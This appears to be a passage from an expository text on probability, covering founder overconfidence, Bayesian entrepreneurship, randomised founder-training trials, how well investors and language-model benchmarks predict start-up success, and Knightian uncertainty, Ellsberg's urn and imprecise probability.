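Of the 1988 owners, a third rated their chance of success at 10 out of 10 and another 48 per cent rated it at least 7, so the average was at least 67 per cent even if everyone else said zero. If the owners were calibrated, at least 67 per cent of them must have succeeded. Only about half of new businesses last five years, so the owners as a group were too optimistic, unless by success they meant something easier than staying open that long. Cooper and his colleagues didn't define success, and an owner who says "10 out of 10" may be expressing determination.

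Private information can explain why founders' estimates differ, but not why they are too optimistic on average. Lena's prototype gave her good reason to go above the base rate, but other founders privately know that a co-founder wants to leave or that a customer hasn't paid. If all founders used what they knew correctly, the good and bad news would average out, and the group's average probability of success would equal its success rate.

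Selection could also explain why founders are too confident, even if people in general aren't. Imagine 1,000 people who are each considering a business that has a 30 per cent chance of success, given everything anyone could find out. Half of them estimate the chance at 10 per cent and half at 50, so their average estimate is right. But the ones who start a business are those who estimated 50 per cent, and only about 30 per cent of them succeed.

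These founders are still making an error, though it isn't what people usually mean by overconfidence. Like Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers, each has failed to ask why she, out of everyone who looked at the idea, is the one going ahead. A founder who knew how unreliable such estimates are would move hers back towards 30 per cent.

A founder doesn't need high confidence to start a business. One who gives herself a 10 per cent chance of success may reasonably go ahead if success would make her rich and failure would cost her a year's salary. Starting a business doesn't prove confidence, since people also found companies to be their own boss.

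### Bayesian entrepreneurship

Some economists and management researchers have built a theory of start-ups on degrees of belief. *Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, edited by Agrawal, Camuffo and colleagues (MIT Press, 2026), describes founders as people who start with prior probabilities, run experiments and update. In *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, Gans (2025) identifies three central ideas in this approach: people hold different beliefs about the same opportunity, founders have stronger priors than others, and people revise their beliefs using Bayes's theorem. He argues that the theory's main predictions hold despite Frank Knight's objection that business uncertainty can't be given a well-founded probability.

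A standard example is the shoe shop Zappos. Its founder, Nick Swinmurn, believed in the late 1990s that people would buy shoes online, which others doubted. The business school HEC Paris describes this as conviction that led to an experiment. Swinmurn photographed shoes in local shops, put the pictures on a website and bought a pair at full price whenever somebody ordered one. He lost money on each sale but learned, at little cost, that people would buy shoes online.

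We can calculate what such a test is worth. Suppose Tess could put $200,000 into Lena's company for a stake that would be worth $1.2 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. She breaks even at a probability of one in six, so at 10 per cent she should refuse. If she waits for the pilot, there is a 24 per cent chance that her probability rises to 25 per cent, which would make the stake worth $100,000 more than it costs. Based on average returns alone, she should pay up to $24,000 for the pilot.

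A very confident founder gets less from the same test. If she starts at 90 per cent and the pilot falls through, halving her odds leaves her at 82 per cent, and she carries on as she would have without the test, so it is worth nothing to her. No test could change the minds of the third of owners who said 10 out of 10, if they meant it as a probability, because Bayes's theorem can't move a probability of 1. The programme's strong priors therefore make its experiments less useful, though a founder still needs some confidence to run a test at all.

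The theory is closer to de Finetti's view than to Jaynes's because it treats differing priors as normal. Jaynes would have asked what Swinmurn knew that the doubters didn't. If Swinmurn knew nothing more than they did, Jaynes would have faulted at least one side, as with the two doctors, even though Swinmurn turned out to be right.

Defenders of differing priors can reply that an economy needs them. If everyone judged every odd idea by the base rate of success, nobody would test most odd ideas, including the few good ones. Gius, in *Essays on Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, studies ideas that are valuable because not everyone sees their worth. The need to test such ideas is a good argument for letting people act on unusual beliefs. It doesn't show that any one of those beliefs is reasonable, because a hundred founders could each be 40 per cent sure of a different idea when only five of the ideas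 will work.

*Belief Dispersion and Entrepreneurial Entry* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which a founder should enter only if her conviction exceeds a threshold that depends on how optimistic her rivals might be. A good test result strengthens her case less if the whole market sees it, because it also encourages her rivals. Lena may therefore have a business reason to keep quiet about a successful pilot, which would leave outsiders with less information.

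### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues have tested whether founders do better if they learn to reason like this. Their first randomised trial, published in 2020, followed 116 start-ups in Milan for about a year. Every founder had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market, but only the treated group learned to write down a theory of why customers would pay, derive predictions from it and decide in advance what result would count against them. The treated founders earned more and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out.

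Novelli (2026), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making as Bayesian Learning*, reports on the later trials, several of which she co-authored. They have included about 4,000 entrepreneurs in cities from London to Dar es Salaam. The largest published analysis combined four trials with 759 firms and followed them for up to 18 months. Treated founders were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and did so 2.7 weeks earlier. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change of direction, rather than none or several.

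Stopping earlier is an improvement only if the abandoned ideas were bad. The researchers checked whether the treated group had abandoned better projects than the control group, judged by outside funding and by experts' ratings at the start, and found no sign of it. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, since experts are poor at judging start-ups. By 2023 the two groups had closed their projects at similar rates, 75.8 per cent of the treated founders and 81.8 per cent of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. The treated founders had started more new projects after closing the old ones, an average of 0.8 each compared with 0.5. The training seems to have brought forward decisions that most founders reach eventually.

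Revenue is harder to interpret. Treated firms earned more, with the top quarter averaging €28,000 more than the control firms and the top 5 per cent €492,000 more. But the comparison covers only firms that were still active. If the training led founders to close weak projects sooner, the remaining firms would earn more on average even if the training had improved none of them. Also, 5 per cent of 759 firms is only about 38 across both groups, so the €492,000 figure depends on very few companies.

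The benefit also varied with timing. In a study by Novelli and Chiara Spina, firms at an average stage of development ended the programme with revenues 13 per cent below the control group's, apparently because their founders went back to rethink basic choices. Firms that were well advanced when they started had revenues 38 per cent above their control group's. In a trial in Tanzania, founders who learned to build a theory before evaluating evidence did better than founders who learned only to evaluate evidence. Bayes's theorem suggests a reason, since a test result has no likelihood without a hypothesis that predicts it.

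It isn't clear that the training made anyone a better Bayesian. Novelli describes scientific method and Bayesian learning as closely similar. The best evidence for the link is that trained founders lowered their own estimates of a project's value before closing it, while closures in the control group were less closely connected to founders' expectations. Åstebro and colleagues note that the trials don't show whether founders' probabilities became more accurate or founders only used them better.

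The trials partly answer Thiel. Nobody can start one company 1,000 times, but researchers can teach a skill to a random half of several hundred founders and compare their results with the other half's. The comparison separates skill from luck for the group, but it can't show how much of any one company's success came from skill.

### A chance that depends on the plan

Ben's and Carla's beliefs about the coin did not affect how it landed, but a founder's beliefs can affect her company by influencing how hard she works and whether other people join her. So Lena's question "What is my chance of success?" is incomplete until she says what she is going to do.

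The rules of probability allow for this, since every probability is conditional on something. Lena's 31 per cent before the pilot assumed that she would work on the company full-time. If she worked on it only in the evenings, she might put it at 12 per cent. An observer who thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that she will go full-time can take a weighted average of the two and get 26 per cent. Lena is choosing between the plans, so she should compare 31 with 12 instead of using that average.

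Thiel was right to title his lecture "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket". A ticket's chance of winning doesn't depend on what its owner does next, but a founder's chance of success depends on the plan, and the base rate for start-ups is an average over people with good plans, bad plans and none. Thiel worried that people who think of the future as a matter of chance stop making definite plans and try to keep all their options open. Estimating each plan's chance of success gives them a reason to choose one.

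It is harder to find the right conditional probabilities. Imagine 200 founders, half with good ideas and half with poor ones, who mostly know which kind they have:

| Idea | Full-time founders | Of whom succeed | Part-time founders | Of whom succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Poor | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| All | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |

Full-time founders succeed more than three times as often as part-time ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. But going full-time adds only 10 points for a founder with a good idea and 5 for one with a poor idea. Most of the gap exists because founders with good ideas are more willing to quit their jobs. An investor who hears that Lena has quit should raise his probability that she will succeed, because her quitting is evidence that her idea is good. Lena should not expect quitting to raise her chance of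 success by 18 points.

Jaynes used an urn to show that a conditional probability needn't measure a causal effect. But a person deciding what to do needs to know what her action will cause, and Jaynes's rules don't distinguish learning that someone quit from deciding to quit. To make that distinction, she has to include in her information why founders quit. Camuffo and colleagues knew why some founders got the training and others didn't, because they assigned it at random.

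Belief can also raise the chance of success directly. Suppose that the share of founders who succeed is 5 per cent plus a fifth of their confidence. The only calibrated founders are those who say 6.25 per cent, because 5 + 6.25/5 = 6.25. Those who are completely certain succeed 25 per cent of the time, four times as often as the calibrated founders, although their confidence is much less accurate.

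Founders ought to be overconfident, as some people conclude, only if they can't work hard or speak persuasively without fooling themselves. Lena can choose the full-time plan because 31 is better than 12, and then work just as hard as somebody who thinks she can't fail. De Meza's finding about lower earnings also suggests that many people lose more by starting the wrong business than they gain from optimism.

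The beliefs of other people are harder for her to control. Suppose that her company has a 60 per cent chance if its engineers stay and 10 per cent if they leave, and that they will stay only if they think it will probably succeed. If everyone expects 60 per cent, the engineers stay and that forecast is right, but if everyone expects 10 per cent, that forecast is also right, because they leave. Nobody can tell which number is right from information about the software or the dentists alone, so two people who know all of it can still disagree until they find out what the engineers think.

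## Investors choosing among start-ups

Hugo, the professional investor, had to judge only Lena's company. The average venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies that might grow very fast, considers two hundred ventures and invests in four, according to Lyonnet and Stern (2025). Its partners question the founders, study the market and lose money when they choose badly. If a probability describes what somebody knows, these partners should separate future winners from losers far better than Tess, who had only a base rate.

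### Partners' scores and later returns

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, 2014) examined the records of a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion and whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. About 60 per cent of the investments lost money, and 10 per cent returned more than five times their cost. The companies that did best had received about the same scores as those that failed. The correlation between score and return was 0.1, where 0 means the scores predicted nothing and 1 means they predicted returns perfectly. For a group of *angel investors*, who invest their own money, the correlation between their interest in a company and its later success was even lower.

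The partners probably knew more than this suggests, because the figures cover only companies they had already chosen. Suppose a firm scores 200 companies and backs the top four, and suppose scores and later success follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.29. A typical chosen company will then do better than about three quarters of the 200. But the chosen companies have such similar scores that, among them, the correlation between score and success is only 0.1. Nobody can check whether this happened, since we don't know how the rejected companies would have done with the firm's money.

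Investors may also know more than their returns show. When several firms see that a company is promising, they bid up the price of its shares, so even a great success may return little on the money invested. Partners could therefore be good at predicting which companies will succeed and still be unable to predict returns.

### Judges in Nigeria

*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, follows both winners and losers of YouWiN!, a Nigerian business competition. In 2011 it attracted 23,844 applications from people who wanted to start or expand a business. The organisers offered the best 6,000 a training course, and 4,517 applicants then submitted business plans. Judges with local business experience spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan without knowing whose it was. The organisers awarded grants averaging almost $50,000 to 1,200 applicants, choosing 480 for their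 scores and 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

The judges' scores barely predicted how the businesses were doing three years later. Among applicants without grants, higher scores went with slightly lower survival, employment, sales and profits, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Among the winners, the scores explained about 2 per cent of the variation in employment and had no detectable connection with survival, sales or profits.

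McKenzie and Sansone also tried machine learning, with 566 facts about each applicant. Predicting that every business without a grant would survive would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time, and predictions from the judges' scores were no more accurate. Three machine-learning methods were right between 60.2 and 66.2 per cent of the time. Predictions from a short puzzle test of abstract reasoning alone were right 67.1 per cent of the time. Even the best models typically identified only a fifth of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth.

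Earlier screening explains part of this. Only 5.5 per cent of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64 per cent of the people invited to the course, and among those who went on to submit plans, education no longer predicted success. The judges also didn't know who would receive a grant, which mattered more than anything in the plans. After three years, 93.6 per cent of the grant winners were running a business, compared with 58.4 per cent of the others. Since the organisers had picked most of the winners at random, most of this gap probably came from the money.

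### Judges who did better

Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied 4,328 new ventures whose founders presented to panels of judges in 96 American competitions. A venture's rank predicted its later funding, its employment and whether it was bought or went public, even when she compared winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The ranks can't have predicted success only by encouraging founders or impressing investors, because they also predicted it in the 61 competitions where the organisers kept them secret.

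In the other 35 competitions, founders privately learned their rank. Learning of a low rank cut a venture's probability of survival by about eight percentage points, which means that many founders respond to bad news and that a forecast can change the outcome once a founder hears it.

In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky analysed ratings of 537 ventures by 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives, who had read short summaries of the ventures but never met the founders. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer websites or business software. Knowledge of the particular industry or science wasn't critical to telling them apart.

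| Study | What the evaluators had | Companies in the sample | Outcome | Did ratings predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | A full investigation | Ones the firm had backed | Return on investment | Barely |
| McKenzie and Sansone | Anonymous written plans | Ones that passed an earlier screening | Survival, jobs, sales, profits | Hardly at all |
| Howell | Founders' presentations | Competition entrants | Funding, jobs, sale or flotation | Yes |
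| Scott and colleagues | Short written summaries | High-growth ventures | Commercial viability | In research-heavy industries |

The industry seems to matter because a summary of a medical device can include evidence that the device works, but no summary of a new app can include what other people use. As in the music market, that partly determines whether people will use the app.

The outcome used to test judges matters too. Investors decide whether a company gets later funding, so a judge can predict it by knowing what investors like, whether or not customers will ever buy anything. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Isolated Investor* that 77 per cent of the investors in new funding rounds had already backed the company or invested alongside its backers. They improved their predictions of funding by having language models play these investors and influence one another. But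 Howell's ranks also predicted employment, so her judges weren't only guessing other investors' tastes.

Survival can be a misleading measure of success. Of the American companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997, 75 per cent had closed by 2007, compared with 66 per cent of similar companies without it. But the venture-backed survivors employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed only two thirds as many as their own group had.

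Averaging the judges' scores also discards information about how much they disagreed. Three judges might give one company 6, 6 and 6, and another 10, 5 and 3, and both would average 6. Gius found that greater disagreement among competition judges predicted more success, especially for distinctive start-ups. Jaynes's robot therefore wouldn't treat the two companies as equal just because their averages match.

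### Language models as investors

Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, compared investors with language models. They counted a start-up as a success if it was bought or went public at a value above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. They measured investors by *precision*, the share of chosen companies that succeed. The market index, which represents backing every start-up at the earliest stage, has a precision of 1.9 per cent. The start-up programme Y Combinator reached 3.2 per cent, or 1.7 times the index, and top-tier venture firms reached 5.6 per cent, or 2.9 times.

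Better-informed investors therefore did better, but about 17 of every 18 companies that the top firms chose still fell short. The top firms' advantage may also come partly from helping the companies they fund and from attracting good founders.

Chen and colleagues gave nine language models a benchmark of 9,000 anonymous profiles of founders, 810 of whom succeeded, and asked them to pick the successes. Each profile describes a founder's education and career before the company existed. GPT-4o got the best overall score, F0.5, which gives precision (the share of picks that succeeded) more weight than the share of successes found. Its precision was 29.1 per cent, and it found 16.2 per cent of the successful founders. DeepSeek-V3 picked only 42 founders, but 24 of them succeeded. F0.5 depends only on the picks, so unlike the Brier score, it does not reward a model for reporting its real probabilities.

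We can't compare 29.1 per cent directly with the top firms' 5.6 per cent, because successes were nearly five times as common in the benchmark as in the market. Chen and colleagues scaled up the investors' figures in proportion, which gives the top firms about 26 per cent, but they warned that precision doesn't scale like this. We can use Bayes's theorem instead. When a top firm chooses a company, the odds of success go from 1.9 : 98.1 to 5.6 : 94.4, so the choice has a likelihood ratio of 3.1. GPT-4o's ratio is 4.2 and DeepSeek-V3's is about 13. If these ratios held in the real market, GPT-4o's picks would succeed 7.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3's 21 per cent. They may well not hold, because real investors have to compete for the companies they want.

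A language model may also recognise a founder it has read about. Chen and colleagues asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. Before the researchers disguised the profiles, a model with web search identified 77 per cent of the founders and one without it identified 17 per cent. After they removed company names, universities and dates, the figures fell to 15 and 1.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 found 21 per cent of the successes in the less disguised profiles and 7 per cent in the final ones, and the researchers suspect that recognition caused most of the difference. A model that recognises a founder isn't forecasting, because it already has information about the outcome, like a technician who has the detector's record of the atom.

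The remaining risk matters most for DeepSeek-V3, because it found only 3 per cent of the successes. If it recognised 1.3 per cent of successful founders, as its sister model did, up to 11 of its 24 correct picks could have come from memory. The researchers found no sign of this in the prediction logs they reviewed, but 42 picks are too few to rule it out.

### Newer tests in 2026

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) looked for the limit of what can be learned from these profiles. In the training data, 8.5 per cent of founders who had never sold a company or taken one public succeeded, compared with 22.8 per cent of those who had done so once and 60 per cent of those who had done so twice. But 84 per cent of the successful founders had no such history, and the rest of their records looked almost the same as those of founders who failed. Ihlamur's model scored 28.1 on the hidden half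 of the data. Adding facts that a language model had extracted from the written profiles didn't help, because the benchmark's creators had generated those profiles from the same records.

Ihlamur concludes that career data has an information ceiling. This is right in general, since no method can extract facts that the records don't contain. But Ihlamur also reports that a system trained by reinforcement learning reached 36.6 on the same benchmark, so the ceiling must be higher than 28.1.

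*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. Only 0.78 per cent of the launches led to a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Three of Google's Gemini models, given eleven rounded facts such as the number of votes, ranked the launches less accurately than a simple regression. That comparison included only 53 successes, so the order could easily change. Having only eleven facts would also limit the accuracy of a much stronger model.

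The best of the trained systems found a real signal. Of the 50 launches it ranked highest in new data, five led to a Series A, about 13 times the base rate. Its score on the main ranking measure fell from 0.126 on the data the researchers used to choose it to 0.037 on the new data. They had tried 144 versions and kept the best, which inflated its first score.

Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), in *DIALECTIC*, restricted their language models to information available when the investors had to decide. They used 259 start-ups that five venture funds had considered. A quarter of these companies later raised a Series A. The investors had backed six, of which two succeeded, and the models' picks succeeded at about the same rate. The investors' record is easy to match, because six of these companies picked at random would include at least two successes nearly half the time.

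Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *DealsFlow*, tested a system that a British fund uses to screen applications. On 142 investments at least three years old, the system's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with later value, compared with 0.1 for the partners' scores. But the partners had scored the companies before the outcomes were known, while the system searched today's web. It found outside confirmation for 64 per cent of the factual categories for companies that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38 per cent for those the fund had written off. Successful companies leave more traces online, so the system's higher correlation may come partly from information that appeared after the fund invested, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

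### Luck and skill

People disagree about whether to call the unpredictable part of success luck. Paul Gompers and colleagues found in 2006 that founders who had already taken one venture-backed company public did so with their next about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for first-time founders. People who emphasise luck point out that even proven founders usually fail, while those who emphasise skill point to the gap between the two groups.

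A gap of this size is compatible with large differences in skill. Suppose 23 per cent of founders succeed 45 per cent of the time, whatever company they start, and the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. Then 18 per cent of first companies succeed, and founders who succeeded once do so again 30 per cent of the time. The skilled founders are four and a half times as likely to succeed, but a single success is weak evidence of skill, because 43 per cent of founders who succeed the first time come from the less skilled group. The real differences in skill may be smaller than in this model if, as Thiel conceded, one success makes the next more likely.

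The evidence about industries is also disputed. Anita McGahan and Michael Porter estimated in 1997 that a company's industry accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in profitability among established American businesses, and features of the business itself for 32 per cent. Those who emphasise luck argue that a founder's industry matters more than her talent, and that Uber, for example, could hardly have grown before smartphones were common. One reply is that choosing an industry takes skill. Jeff Bezos noticed in 1994 that internet use was growing rapidly and that online shops didn't have to collect sales tax in most states. He didn't cause either, but he knew about both when he chose to sell books online.

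If there is no physical chance, luck is whatever affected the result without the person being able to know it beforehand, so it depends on whose knowledge we mean. If Lena's main rival goes bankrupt, that is luck relative to what Lena could know, but not relative to what the rival's accountant could know. How much of business success is luck therefore depends on which information counts. The Nigerian results show that success was mostly luck relative to the business plans, but not relative to everything anyone could have found out. A believer in physical chance may add that some of the rest was truly undetermined, which neither these studies nor the music experiment could detect.

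### Backing companies that will probably fail

Investors can make money without predicting well. Kerr and colleagues calculated that about 55 per cent of the American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of all the money returned. The table shows an imaginary fund that has the same proportions, invests $1 million in each of 100 companies and doubles its money.

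| Result | Companies | Average return from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 55 | $0.36 million | $20 million |
| Up to five times the investment | 39 | $2.05 million | $80 million |
| More than five times | 6 | $16.7 million | $100 million |

Without its six big successes, the fund would have turned $94 million into $100 million. Missing one of them would have cost it far more than backing another failure, which can lose at most $1 million. Bessemer Ventures turned down Google, and Union Square Ventures turned down Airbnb. It is therefore odd that F0.5 penalises bad picks more than missed successes, though the benchmarks' designers reply that analysts' time is scarce.

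If every failure returns nothing, an investor breaks even when the return on a success, as a multiple of the investment, is 1 divided by its probability. At the index's 1.9 per cent, successes must return about 53 times the investment, and at the top firms' 5.6 per cent, about 18 times. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, or 320 times as much. An investor who had known in 1999 that success would return 320 times the investment should have accepted any probability of success above 0.3 per cent.

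Investors can also pay for information before they commit all their money, as Tess could by waiting for the pilot. Venture firms do this by investing in stages and stopping when the early results are bad. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a $110 project with a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000 loses money on average. But an investor could pay up to $89, without losing money on average, for a test that has a one in ten chance of raising the probability of success to 10 per cent and otherwise shows that the project will fail.

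These calculations are about averages, so they are more useful to a fund than to a founder. If each company has a 2 per cent chance of a huge success, a fund with 100 unrelated companies has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. An investor who backs four has an 8 per cent chance, and a founder with one company has a 2 per cent chance.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for investors to learn whether they have any skill. An investor whose choices each have a 2 per cent chance of huge success will have none in 100 attempts 13 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, this happens 37 per cent of the time. The first investor's average return is twice as high, but 100 attempts without a huge success would favour a 1 per cent chance over a 2 per cent chance by less than 3 to 1.

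## Ellsberg's urn and ventures without precedent

The investors got their success rates by counting past companies. A founder whose product has no predecessor has no obvious companies to count, so some economists conclude that her chance of success can't be given a well-founded number.

The best-known version of this view comes from Knight (1921). In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can. Roulette players can calculate their odds from the way the wheel is made, and life insurers can estimate theirs by counting deaths. Knight thought that most business decisions, such as whether to enlarge a factory, concern situations too unusual for either method.

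Knight's theory of profit depends on this distinction. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst every year, but he knows roughly what share, so he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. He can insure against a fire. His rivals can do the same, so competition leaves nobody a profit for bearing such risks. But no insurer can work out the probability that customers will want a new product, so whoever launches it has to rely on her own judgement and take the resulting profit or loss. Knight thought that some people have much better judgement than others, and that profit is their reward for it.

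*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) quotes other examples that John Maynard Keynes gave in 1937, including the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. Keynes saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability in these cases. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Taken literally, this is too strong, because anyone in 1937 could be almost certain that copper would still be cheaper than gold in 1957. But nothing they knew would have justified giving a rise in the price of copper a probability of 40 per cent rather than 60.

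Gilboa and Marinacci find a milder form of the problem in medicine. John is 70, smokes and has high cholesterol. Five online calculators put his risk of heart disease over the next ten years at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. Their designers chose different variables, data and statistical methods. Gilboa and Marinacci think John would be right to say he doesn't know where between 25 and 50 per cent his risk lies.

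### Ellsberg's two choices

Daniel Ellsberg used this kind of ignorance to test probability theory. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people don't want to follow Savage's rules of choice. In the most famous one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. People first choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

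| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A and D. A has exactly 30 winning balls and D has exactly 60, whereas B could have anywhere from 0 to 60 and C from 30 to 90.

No set of probabilities leads to both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a person who relies on probabilities should take whichever bet is more likely to win, however cautious she is about money. Choosing A over B means that r is greater than b. Choosing D over C means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r.

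Savage would have said that these people had made a mistake. If the ball is yellow, A and B pay the same, as do C and D, so yellow shouldn't influence either choice. Ellsberg disagreed, because these people chose deliberately and followed a consistent rule.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, supported Savage with an argument in which a coin toss decides which bet a person gets. The first package gives her A on heads and D on tails, the two bets she likes. The second gives her B on heads and C on tails, the two she rejected. If the ball is red, the first package pays on heads and the second on tails. If it is black, the first pays on tails and the second on heads. If it is yellow, both pay on tails. So each package wins with probability one half whatever colour is drawn, although she prefers the first package's bet whichever way the coin lands.

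She can reply that the toss cancels the unknown proportion, which was all she disliked about B and C. But suppose she owns the second package. Before the toss, she would pay nothing to exchange it for the first, but after the toss she would pay for the exchange whatever the result. Nothing she learns from the toss seems to justify this change, so Raiffa's argument seems to show that the usual choices are a mistake for someone who is sure that nobody has tampered with the urn.

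Outside experiments, people are seldom sure of that. If she suspects that the person offering the bets will fill the urn after hearing her choice, she should expect few black balls if she picks B and few yellow ones if she picks C. A and D are then more likely to win. Her habit may be a sensible one learned from dealing with people who knew more than she did.

Ambiguity aversion may also be weaker than its fame suggests. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, started with an urn of ten red balls and twenty that were black or white in unknown proportion, and changed the number of red balls until people were indifferent between the bets. The principle of indifference, which makes black and white equally probable, predicted the choices better than its rivals. Ambiguity aversion appeared "only as a secondary phenomenon".

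### A penny and life on Mars

Even if the usual choices are a mistake, people are right that they know less about black than about red. Jaynes expressed this kind of difference in the chapter *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003) by comparing a penny that someone has examined and found to be honest with the claim that there was once life on Mars. He gave both heads and life on Mars a probability of about one half. Five tails in a row wouldn't change his probability of heads, but a single new fact could completely change his probability of life on Mars.

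He represented the difference with a set of unusual statements. For any statement A, the statement A_p means that the probability of A is p whatever else one learns:

P(A | A_p and E) = p, for any further evidence E.

Someone who isn't sure which A_p to accept can spread her probability over them. If g(p) describes the spread, her probability for A is the average value of p:

P(A) = ∫ p g(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

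A spread concentrated at one half and a flat one from 0 to 1 both give A a probability of one half. Jaynes also thought his robot could save memory by storing the spread and discarding the individual facts behind it.

Suppose Mira has built a machine that turns a café's used coffee grounds into heating fuel, and nobody has ever sold one. She has no idea whether cafés will want it, so she starts with a flat spread for the statement that the next café she visits will order one. The first three cafés all order, so by Laplace's rule of succession her probability for the next one is 4/5. Mira also has a familiar coin, and she is as confident that it is fair as if she had seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

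| Evidence | Probability that the next toss is heads | Probability that the next café orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5000 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.5005 | 0.67 |
| Three successes | 0.5015 | 0.80 |
| Three failures | 0.4985 | 0.20 |

The width of the spread determines how much the evidence changes her probability. After one success, her probability rises by the variance of p divided by its average. The rise is 1/12 divided by 1/2, or 1/6, for the cafés and about 0.0005 for the coin.

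On this view, Knight's uncertainty is a wide spread of possible values for p, and Mira can still give her next visit a probability. The essay *the ap distribution*, published on the website LessWrong, explains p as the probability she would reach after unlimited evidence. One reader objected that statisticians already use the same mathematics and call p an unknown parameter. Another replied that Jaynes's version is more general, because it can summarise what someone knows about any statement.

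The first reader is right about the cafés, where p works like the drug's cure rate. For life on Mars, there is no long series of cases, and Jaynes's definition can't be literally true, because a fossil would make life certain whichever A_p we had accepted. The definition works only if we first say what kind of evidence counts, as we had to for the two machines that showed why "reducible" uncertainty is ambiguous.

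### Choosing after a look

In Ellsberg's urn, the spread for red is concentrated at 1/3. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally probable, the spread for black runs from 0 to 2/3 and averages 1/3. Jaynes's robot would therefore be indifferent between A and B. The A_p distribution explains why the bets feel different but gives no reason to prefer A.

The difference matters if she can learn something before she chooses. Suppose that she may draw one ball, look at it and put it back. If it is black, she should expect 40.3 black balls instead of 30, and the probability of drawing black next rises to 0.448. If it isn't black, she can bet on red and win with probability 1/3. Her overall chance of winning is now

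1/3 × 0.448 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.372.

If she had known that there were exactly 30 black balls, looking at one would have been useless. So an unknown proportion is an advantage for someone who can test before committing. Mira is in this position, because three visits to cafés took her little effort and could change her plans.

Mira's flat spread is the weak point. Somebody who thinks new products usually fail might start as if eight cafés had already refused, which gives the first order a probability of 0.1. After the same three orders, she would give the next one a probability of 4/13, or 0.31, while Mira gives it 0.80. For a product without precedent, it is hard to say which starting point is right, and Jaynes had no general method for deciding, as he admitted when discussing the wine and water.

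### When a precise probability is justified

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, argue that consistent probabilities are neither enough for rational belief nor always necessary for it. To show that consistency isn't enough, they imagine a graduate student who is certain he is one of the world's best economists. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes's theorem and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He is consistent but deluded. Jaynes would have agreed, since he never thought consistency was enough.

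Their other claim does conflict with Jaynes's view. Economists often imagine a complete list of possible worlds, each specifying everything relevant, including anything people might learn. Any fact that could help someone choose a prior is then already in the list, so they must choose the prior before learning that fact. Gilboa and colleagues see no remaining basis for the choice. They don't object to probabilities for narrower questions when people have met similar problems before.

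Jaynes could reply that his prior always starts from particular information. This works for the urn, where our information doesn't distinguish black from yellow, but not for the price of copper. Gilboa and colleagues are therefore right that for some questions we have too little information to single out one probability, though there is no sharp line between these questions and the others.

Gilboa and Marinacci add that someone who picks a number arbitrarily should hesitate to base important decisions on it. If she has good reasons for the number, other people should come to accept it too.

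### Ranges of probabilities

Some statisticians and philosophers therefore replace the single number with a range, an approach known as *imprecise probability*. We have already seen that Cox's theorem and the betting argument only assume that a single number is enough. Someone who uses a range starts from many priors and updates each of them by Bayes's theorem. In a version by the statistician Peter Walley, every prior counts for as much as two observations. After r successes in n trials, the probability of another success runs from

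r/(n + 2) to (r + 2)/(n + 2).

Mira's range is 0 to 1 before her first visit and 0.6 to 1 after three orders. For the drug that cured 70 of 100 patients, it is 0.686 to 0.706. So the range shows both how much evidence there is and which way it points. But the choice of two is itself a judgement. The sceptic's 0.31 is outside Mira's range because the sceptic's prior counted for as much as ten visits.

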